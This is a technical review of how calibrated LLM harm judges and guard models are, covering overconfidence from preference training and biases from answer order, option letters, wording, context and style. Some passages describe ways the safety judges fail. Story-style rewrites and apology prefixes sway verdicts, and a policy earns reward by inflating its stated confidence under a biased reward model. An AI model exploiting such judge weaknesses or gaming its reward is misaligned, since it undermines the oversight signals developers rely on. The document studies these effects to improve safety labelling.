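Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and want evaluators to always specify which one they are testing. That distinction may not be specific enough. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, making 20 comparisons.

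Token confidence depended on the prompt that preceded the answer. For exactly the same answers, it averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so the choice of prompt reversed which signal ranked answers better on average. The signal with the lower ECE also changed in 8 of the 20 comparisons.

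Adding an instruction to give only a short answer was enough to remove stated confidence's advantage in ranking. Moving the word "Answer:" elsewhere in the prompt made little difference.

A harm judge that answers with one letter should be less affected by this problem. When Kim and Kang showed the models the options and asked for a letter, which signal ranked better never changed, and ECE shifted only slightly for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, ECE still shifted by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on the other. It is safest to measure calibration with the exact prompt that will produce the labels.

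Stated confidence can depend more on an answer's wording than on whether it is correct, and this matters more for judges because they rate text that someone else wrote. Kim and Kang replaced the model's own answer with a supplied one and had the model write only the probability. The correct answer got 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of cases it got less. Replacing one accepted wording of a correct answer with the dataset's standard wording raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers. These were short factual answers, but a pointwise harm judge's probability could also depend more on phrasing than on content.

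The scoring method can also change which signal ranks best. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a system discards its least confident answers. When a signal has only a few distinct values, many answers tie, and the researcher must choose how to draw the curve between the points. Switching between a stepped curve and straight lines moved sample agreement from best to worst. Hu's AURC figures for stated confidence and sample agreement come from equally coarse signals, so small differences between those two columns don't mean much.

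### Frontier models' stated probabilities

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The models stated a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers used the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and ranking.

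Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

The best Brier scores reflect more than high accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score was better than the 0.143 it would have got by stating 82.7% confidence every time. But some of that improvement was easy to get, because models defaulted to 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which are easier to recognise than harmful responses.

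ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. That is a weak conclusion for the top two, whose scores are the same to three decimal places, but the spread among the other models supports the broader point that accuracy is a poor guide to calibration.

Question difficulty has a large effect on calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 somewhat older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the real chance of being right was 9.6%.

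Five of the models were reasoning models, and they were much better calibrated on that task across all levels of difficulty, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models. They also gave round values less often, in 61% of their answers against 91%. The models as a group were still overconfident when rating supplied answers, half of which were fabricated. Of these tests, that one is the closest to a judge's work.

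If harm judges behave the same way, their labels will be too confident on borderline responses and not confident enough on obvious ones. A developer could detect this by measuring calibration separately on responses where human raters disagree and responses where they agree.

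## Why preference training makes judges overconfident

Most of the judges described so far were too sure of their verdicts, while the pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions were close to calibrated. The main difference is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, followed by preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use log loss, but preference training usually maximises a reward, which affects the model's probabilities very differently.

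### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text contains many questions that look alike to the model, and (A) is the right answer to 60% of them. If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.7, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.673, the minimum.

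*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretrained models are calibrated. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. The explanation also assumes, plausibly, that training finds all the easy adjustments.

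They tested the idea on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers had the same meaning. Pretrained models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models and pretrained models that reasoned first were not. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated than the preference-trained one, which suggests that the miscalibration starts with preference training rather than with fine-tuning in general.

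### How 70/30 odds become near certainty

Take 100 questions that look alike to the model, where (A) is right in 70 and (B) in 30. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model answers (A) with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward keeps rising until q, the probability of answering (A), reaches 1. Answering (A) 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while always answering (A) earns 0.70. The reward depends only on the sampled answer, so a calibrated probability of 0.7 brings no extra reward.

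Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the KL penalty, with a weight β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability for an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability and r(y) is the reward. With two answers, training simply adds a term to the logit:

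new logit of (A) = old logit of (A) + (r_A − r_B)/β

If the starting model was calibrated, its logit was 0.85. The average rewards are 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B), a difference of 0.4, so the results are:

| Penalty weight β | Probability of (A) after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999 |

(A) is still right in only 70 of the 100 questions. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, because it already favoured (A), so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see nothing wrong. But using 0.992 instead of 0.7 as a pairwise soft label raises the target reward gap from 0.85 to 4.8.

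The same thing happens when the 70/30 split reflects real disagreement between raters. Xiao and colleagues point out that without a penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. They call this disappearance of the minority view preference collapse. With a penalty, the model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model was evenly divided.

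Researchers disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, which preserves the starting model's leanings. Replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety brought Llama-2-7B closer to the reward model's preferences, lowering the KL divergence from 2.23 to 1.57. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising expected reward and treats the penalty as limiting it. The formula is consistent with both explanations, but when β is small, the reward term is much larger than the other term.

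If two answers earn equal rewards, the formula keeps the starting model's proportions between them, but a trained model may not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model can't represent the ideal solution exactly and, when β is small, will tend to settle on a single valid answer because that is easy to learn.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of the MMLU exam, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. Both figures cover the probabilities of all four options, which tends to make the error look small because most wrong options correctly get a probability near 0.

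Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison for six open models, also counting all four options. They tested each post-trained model with both the plain prompt they gave the pretrained model and the chat format that users normally see.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, chat | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat |
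|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but less calibrated after post-training. Post-training added 0.131 to the ECE on average and the chat format added another 0.027, so most of the increase comes from training rather than from the prompt format. In each family, the larger model's calibration worsened at most about half as much as the smaller one's.

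The researchers also asked the models whether a supplied answer was correct, which is closer to what a pointwise judge does. ECE was again higher for all six post-trained models in the chat format. It rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B.

These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from preference training. The size of the change varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B lost about 0.05, which a developer might tolerate, and Gemma 3 4B lost 0.36.

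### Can calibration be restored?

Preference training mostly compares whole responses, while a judge's verdict may be a single letter. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference collapse carries over from whole responses to multiple-choice answers. In their account, a model that has learned to favour one response heavily also puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. This would explain why preference-trained models are overconfident on exams, but it is not the only possible explanation.

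They then tried to restore calibration in four open models. They trained each one on 3,000 exam questions, using log loss on the correct letter, and tested it on 2,000 others. They measured ECE only on the chosen answer.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
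| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

A short return to log loss was enough to repair most of the calibration error, and adding an explicit penalty for that error made little difference. Both results fit the explanation from log loss. Calibration also improved on an exam that the researchers hadn't used in training, where Mistral's ECE fell from 0.132 to 0.042.

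A heavier version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the text of the questions, raised accuracy to between 60% and 85%, but ECE was then between 0.05 and 0.10, even with the explicit penalty. Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Below it, in what they call the calibratable regime, a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy, while above it, improving either one worsens the other.

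Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model, so the researchers infer which side a model is on from how the training turns out. The threshold also can't be a strict limit on ECE, because a model of any accuracy can get an ECE of 0 by always stating its average accuracy, as the flat judge in the previous section does. It's safer to read the result as a description of fine-tuning, in which a little training with log loss on questions with known answers restores calibration, and pushing hard for accuracy loses some of it.

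The starting figures aren't typical of preference-trained models, because the researchers chose these four models for their poor calibration. They found Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B decently calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as the main calibration failure of preference-trained models, but its experiments used the same four models, so it adds little evidence about how common the problem is.

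### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how stated confidence affects which responses two models prefer. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response in RewardBench's response pairs, then checked which version each model preferred. One model was ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model. The other was Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities can serve as rewards.

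| Preference | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Better response over worse, no confidence given | 92% | 75% |
| Better response: high-confidence copy over low-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response: high-confidence copy over low-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |
| Worse response with high confidence over better response with low confidence | 59% | 36% |

A preference for high confidence is reasonable when the response is good. It is a defect in the third row, where the response is the worse of the pair and a score expressing doubt would fit better. The last row shows that, for ArmoRM, the added line often outweighed the difference in quality. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model.

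Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of each response that state high or low confidence. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if the response was the better one in its preference pair, and the low-confidence copy higher if it was the worse one.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining response, and compares that score r̂ with a running average of past scores, Δ. The reward is then

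r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0 and the model states 0.9. A response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9, and a response that scores 0.5 earns only 0.1. Had the model stated 0.1 for the weaker response, it would have earned 0.9.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama3-8B trained with ordinary PPO had an ECE of 0.173 when it answered directly. PPO-M lowered this to 0.121 and PPO-C to 0.046. Both kept accuracy within a percentage point of ordinary PPO's.

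The same experiments are good evidence that the effect is not uniform. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama3-8B's ECE in 9 of 12 tests compared with the supervised model it started from. For Mistral-7B, it raised ECE in 8 of 12, mostly by very little. Accuracy is part of the explanation. When Llama3-8B reasoned through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose slightly, from 0.985 to 0.996, so ECE fell because accuracy improved.

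A control experiment better isolates the effect of the reward model's bias. The researchers asked for a confidence score on some prompts during PPO but kept the original reward model. Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 tests, including CommonsenseQA with reasoning, where it was 0.265 instead of 0.177. So a biased reward model harms calibration most when the policy states its confidence during training and can earn reward by inflating it.

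### More confidence in its own answers

Post-trained models also rate an answer more highly if it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six chat models a question with one of its options and asked them to judge whether the answer was correct. The same content appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

Every model's confidence was higher for the answer in the assistant's turn, however it was measured. The average difference was 0.16 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for a stated percentage and 0.27 for a phrase such as "somewhat high". Calibration was worse too, with ECE higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

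A harm judge normally reads the response it is judging in the user's turn, which is the better arrangement. The bias becomes a problem when the developer asks the judge, in the same conversation, how sure it is of its verdict, because the verdict is the judge's own answer. Presenting the verdict in the user's turn of a new prompt should help, although the experiment used exam answers and not verdicts on harm.

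The experiment changed only the label on the answer, so it also doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing. It didn't test whether a judge is too lenient towards a policy trained from the same model.

### What carries over to harm labels

Constitutional AI avoided much of this problem by taking its plain soft labels from a pretrained model. Bai and colleagues also used an assistant whose probabilities they had to clamp, but it differed from the pretrained model in both training and reasoning, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its overconfidence.

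Judges today are usually post-trained, because such models follow instructions without solved examples and tend to be more accurate. But the before-and-after comparisons above all use questions with known answers, not verdicts on harm. Hu measured verdicts on harm but tested no pretrained models. We therefore know that post-training often inflates confidence on exam questions, and that post-trained judges are overconfident about harm, but we are inferring that post-training causes their overconfidence about harm.

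Preference training probably makes harm judges overconfident, since a harm judge's verdict comes from the same kind of token as an exam answer. But it can't be the only cause. Developers fine-tune guard models directly on safe and unsafe labels, and most of the nine guards that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested were overconfident as well. Log loss favours calibrated probabilities only on data like the training data, and guards are often used on responses that look different.

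### Does safety training push verdicts towards "harmful"?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so it might also make the model quicker to call something harmful. This would be a different error from overconfidence. Overconfidence multiplies the logit and pushes probabilities away from 0.5 in both directions, whereas a lean towards "harmful" adds to the logit and pushes them all upwards:

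| Probability of harm before | Logit tripled | Logit raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The two errors look almost the same at 0.7 but lead to opposite verdicts at 0.3. A general lean towards "harmful" would mostly distort pointwise labels, because a pairwise judge has to pick one response as less harmful even if it rates both as harmful.

Hu's results don't support a general lean in one direction. Of two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, while OLMo-2-7B passed most harmful items. Two commercial models also leaned lenient: gpt-4.1-mini missed a quarter of harmful items and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, and gpt-5.4-mini missed 19% and wrongly flagged 10%.

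Results on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones written to sound dangerous, hint at the opposite. Even the more balanced models raised more false alarms there than on ordinary dialogue. Safety training could have made them more likely to flag alarming words, but a pretrained model might make the same mistakes. A direct test would run the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model on the same harm items and check whether post-training made the logits larger, shifted them, or both.

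The closest comparison in Hu's data is between the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning version, which has a much lower ECE. The chat version flagged nearly everything, while the reasoning version wrongly flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. Different post-training can therefore give the same model very different errors. Distillation uses log loss rather than reward to train a model to predict a stronger model's text, so the better calibration is compatible with the mechanism above, but it could equally come from the reasoning.

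## How answer order and wording move the probability

A judge's probability also depends on details unrelated to harm, such as which response comes first or which letter stands for "unsafe". Like a general bias towards "harmful", these details mostly add an offset to the logit. Their effect is easier to remove than most errors when the developer can repeat the question with the detail reversed.

### Order bias as a constant in the logit

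Let s be the logit that the judge would give to "A is less harmful" if order had no effect, and let b be a bonus for the response that comes first. The judge's logit for A is s + b when A comes first and s − b when B comes first, because the bonus then goes to B. A negative b means the judge favours whichever response comes second.

The average of the two logits is s, whatever b is:

[(s + b) + (s − b)] / 2 = s

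Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two answer orders doesn't recover the unbiased probability, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose the unbiased logit is s = 1 and the order bias is b = 2. The two logits are then 3 and −1, so the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.27 in the other. Their mean is 0.61, but the unbiased probability is 0.73. As a training label, 0.61 sets a target reward gap of 0.45 instead of 1.

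The distortion grows with the bias. The table gives the mean of the two probabilities for a pair with s = 1 and a clearer pair with s = 3.

| Order bias b | Mean probability, s = 1 | Mean probability, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When the bias is strong, nearly every label ends up close to 0.5, which can be mistaken for genuine uncertainty. A label of 0.52 could be the mean of 0.52 in both orders, or of 0.99 in one order and 0.05 in the other. A developer who stores only the mean can't tell these cases apart, so it's worth storing both readings. Half the difference between their logits also estimates the bias b for that pair.

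The mean probability is always on the same side of 0.5 as the unbiased probability, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. A developer who rounds the labels before comparing them with human choices will see no difference between the two averages.

Most judges are overconfident, so a pull towards 0.5 could improve their calibration by accident. But the strength of the pull depends on b, which is unrelated to how often the judge is right. It is cleaner to remove the order bias first and then correct the overconfidence that remains in s.

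### Which average the pipelines use

Lee, Phatale and colleagues seem to have averaged probabilities rather than logits when they combined the two answer orders, so their soft labels were probably closer to 0.5 than the judge's preferences would be without order bias.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tencent pipeline in which ChatGPT reasons about two responses and then writes a score for each. ChatGPT scores each pair in both orders, and the pipeline averages each response's two scores. If coming first adds a fixed number of points, each response gets the bonus once and it cancels, as it does with logits. The pipeline then keeps only the ranking, not the size of the difference, so its labels are hard.

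Some other procedures implicitly average probabilities. One samples ten verdicts, five in each answer order, and uses the share that favour A as the label. Another runs each pair once in a random order, so the reward model is trained on labels like 0.95 for some pairs and 0.27 for similar ones, and log loss is lowest when it predicts their mean, 0.61.

Averaging logits can let one extreme reading dominate. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9999 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average logit corresponds to 0.988, while the mean probability is 0.70. This particularly affects judges that reason before answering, since their final probabilities are often extreme. For those judges, a developer can average the probabilities over several reasoning chains within each order, convert the two results to logits, and average those.

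### How large the bias is

Early measurements suggested that order bias was mainly a problem for small judges. Lee, Phatale and colleagues showed PaLM 2 pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times. The largest version did this on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest version chose the first response 94% of the time, while the middle one chose the second response 91% of the time and the smallest 99%. So even the sign of b can differ within one model family.

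Answer order still affects newer models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports how often a judge's verdict failed to reverse when the answers were swapped, using 1,120 pairs of general answers. The rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, eight judges were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average, and the best of them 24.4%.

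These rates depend on how close the pairs are as well as on b. In the additive model, the order changes the verdict only when s is smaller in magnitude than b, so the same judge looks more biased on a set of close pairs. This fits a finding in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that order bias is strongest when the two responses are similar in quality.

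Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated the bias itself. Their model has the same additive form, with an extra term for ties that cancels out when comparing A with B. They prove that verdicts in both orders are enough to separate the judge's preference from its order bias, while verdicts in a single order confound the two. On comparisons of summaries, their estimates correspond to a b of −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on one pair.

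If the same values of b applied to token probabilities, a pair that deserved 0.73 would get a mean probability of 0.51 from Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.68 from GPT-4o-mini and 0.73 from DeepSeek. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred b from written verdicts, not token probabilities.

Order effects can also be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time, and the response in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time. Without position bias, the rate would be 20%.

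### Order bias on safety comparisons

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured order bias in safety judgments. They had 11 judges from 2024 decide which of two responses was safer, or call a tie, on 2,303 pairs about misinformation, self-harm and three other areas of harm. The table shows how many percentage points one model's win rate over another changed when its responses moved to the other position, and which position each judge favoured.

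| Family | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70B: 18, first | 8B: 4, first |
| Command R | R Plus: 13, first | R: 0 |
| Mistral | Large: 12, second | 8x7B: 1, second |
| Claude 3 | Sonnet: 16, second | Haiku: 29, second |
| GPT-4 | 4o: 15, second | 4o Mini: 23, second |

The remaining judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured the second position by 4 points. In three of the five families the larger judge was more biased, so a developer can't rely on using a larger judge to fix the bias.

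The same study gives a reason to doubt that b is constant. Each judge also compared two identical responses, for which s should be 0. Command R favoured the second copy by 36 points but showed no shift on real pairs. Llama 3 8B favoured the first copy by 64 points but shifted by only 4 on real pairs. Some of this difference is expected, since order matters most when the responses are equally good, but b may also depend on the content. Averaging logits still removes the bias if b varies between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. Estimating a single b from identical responses and subtracting it everywhere would be less reliable.

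Another approach is to fine-tune a judge to give consistent verdicts in both orders. Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, but without such fine-tuning it is probably worth it for soft labels, given how large the shifts are.

### Option letters and the wording of the policy

Pointwise judges have a similar bias when they answer with a letter. In the main Safety-Flag test, (A) always meant flagging the content, so a preference for (A) would make a judge look strict. Hu checked this with four models on three of the benchmarks (12 cases). He swapped the letters in one version of the prompt and paraphrased the policy in another, then checked whether the more common type of error, false alarms or misses, stayed the same.

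The paraphrase kept the direction of error in 11 of the 12 cases. Swapping the letters reversed it in four, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. The largest reversal was OLMo's on Ethics, the benchmark of everyday moral judgments. There, the swap raised the share of harmless items OLMo wrongly flagged from 3% to 73% and lowered the share of harmful items it missed from 80% to 2%.

The error rates can also change greatly without reversing direction. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything in the main test. On these three benchmarks, swapping the letters cut its average false-alarm rate from 88% to 37% and raised its miss rate only from 7% to 11%. Much of its apparent strictness was therefore a preference for the letter (A), or for the option in that position. The paraphrase alone cut its false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

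As with response order, the remedy is to run the judge with both assignments of letters and average the logits. Suppose a judge's unbiased logit for "unsafe" is −1, a probability of 0.27, and the judge adds 2 to the logit of whichever answer is labeled (A). It gives a harm probability of 0.73 when (A) means unsafe and 0.05 when (B) does, and averaging the two logits recovers 0.27. Using only one assignment shifts every pointwise label in the same direction. For pairwise labels, random order at least prevents this, because each response gets the bonus equally often.

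One number may also not be enough to describe a judge's preference for a letter. When the letters were swapped, OLMo flagged far more items on Ethics and WildGuard but slightly fewer on XSTest. A letter preference measured on one benchmark could have the wrong sign on another, so each item needs to be run with both letter assignments.

### Equivalent instructions, different rates of harm

Rewording the instruction can have effects as large as changing the answer order, but there is no natural opposite wording to cancel them. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim check or an overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

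The judge applied all 12 prompts to six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Among prompts that had the same structure and either all included a persona or all lacked one, wording alone accounted for a difference of up to 20.1 points. One of the stricter wordings called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and a more lenient one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

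Most of this sensitivity came from copyright, where the rate of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points between prompts. In the other six categories it varied by 5.4 points at most, and for harassment it didn't vary at all, because the judge found no response harmful under any prompt. Copyright cases are often open to interpretation, so a small change in strictness can reverse many verdicts. Zhang collected no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate. It also recorded only verdicts, so it would have missed shifts in soft labels that didn't cross 0.5, which could affect many more responses.

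### An empty response to an unsafe prompt

The surrounding conversation can also change a response's label. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the response with a single space, which can't be harmful. They used 100 safe and 100 unsafe user prompts and recorded the average probability each guard gave that the response was safe.

| User prompt | Llama-Guard | Llama-Guard2 | Llama-Guard3 |
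|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 62.1% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Unsafe | 29.0% | 21.5% | 16.4% |

The guards' outputs depended largely on the prompt, although the guards were instructed to assess the response. This could be a serious problem for refusals, which are short and are the right response to many unsafe prompts. For Llama-Guard3, the two averages correspond to logits of about 0.5 and −1.6. Suppose the words of a polite refusal add 2 to the logit for "safe". The refusal would then get a 0.93 probability of being safe after a safe prompt but only 0.59 after an unsafe one. Its pointwise harm label after the unsafe prompt would be 0.41, when the right label is close to 0.

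This error should mostly cancel in pairwise labels, because both responses follow the same prompt. If the prompt adds the same amount to both responses' logits, the difference between those logits doesn't change.

Liu, Huang and colleagues did not test real refusals, and a space is an unusual input. Guards are trained on many refusals and probably handle them better. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on responses to requests taken largely from harmful-request datasets, and the model flagged only 6 of the 50 harmless responses. So the prompt doesn't usually decide the verdict, but it could still move the probabilities for many refusals away from 0 without getting them flagged. A developer can check this by scoring a few hundred refusals and looking at the probabilities.

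Guards also favor one label when there is nothing to judge. When the prompt and response were each just a space, Llama-Guard3 gave a 98.8% probability of safe, WildGuard 77.7% and Aegis-Guard-Defensive 29.4%. In the additive model, the logit for an empty input estimates the guard's built-in bias, which contextual calibration removes. But Llama-Guard3's probability of safe fell from 98.8% to 62.9% when a safe prompt replaced the empty one, so its bias on an empty input may differ from its bias in a real conversation.

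A single word can also change the probability substantially. When classifying user prompts, Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% if the prompt was only a space, but 18.2% if it was only the word "unsafe". WildGuard's probability fell less, from 99.5% to 92.0%.

### The style of the response

Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias caused by the response's own features. If a judge is biased toward a certain tone, that tone raises the response's logit in both positions, and the increase becomes part of s.

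Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or a story. People relabelled the rewritten versions and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so any change in the judge's verdicts came from the style. The table shows the error rates for the originals and the stories.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
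|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The story format raised misses and lowered false alarms for ShieldGemma, WildGuard and HarmBench's judge, as would happen if every logit shifted towards "safe". Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. WildGuard's increase amounts to five extra misses out of 50 harmful responses, so only the larger changes are reliable. Bullet points slightly improved accuracy for all four judges.

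Apologies had a stronger effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests. They added an apology to the start of a response, such as a sentence saying that the chatbot can't respond, and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy over the original by 97 points, although the two were equally safe. On real pairs, adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Making responses longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points.

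A judge with this bias would give a soft label well above 0.5 to a response that apologises and then complies. Neither averaging over answer order nor asking the judge again with the same prompt would lower the label.

### What averaging over wordings removes

To reduce the effect of any single instruction, a developer can ask the question in several ways and average the logits. The logit for one wording is roughly

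logit = s + c + w

where w is specific to that wording and c is a bias that all the wordings share. Averaging over K unrelated wordings divides the typical size of w by √K, but leaves c as it was. Suppose s = 1, c = 0 and w typically varies by 0.8 either way. One wording gives labels between about 0.55 and 0.86 for a pair that deserves 0.73. Four wordings narrow the range to 0.65–0.80, and 16 narrow it to 0.69–0.77. If the developer also runs both orders, 16 wordings take 32 runs per pair.

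Constitutional AI gets part of the benefit of averaging over wordings without extra computation, because it draws a principle at random for each comparison. The reward model then averages over the labels, so the result is closer to a mean of probabilities than a mean of logits.

Unlike paraphrases, different principles can cover different kinds of harm. If a response has a 0.9 chance of being the less harmful one under a principle about illegal acts and a 0.3 chance under a principle about rudeness, the mean of 0.6 reflects the mix of principles, not uncertainty about either one. Averaging the probabilities is reasonable, as it is for raters with different standards, but the label then depends on which principles the developer included.

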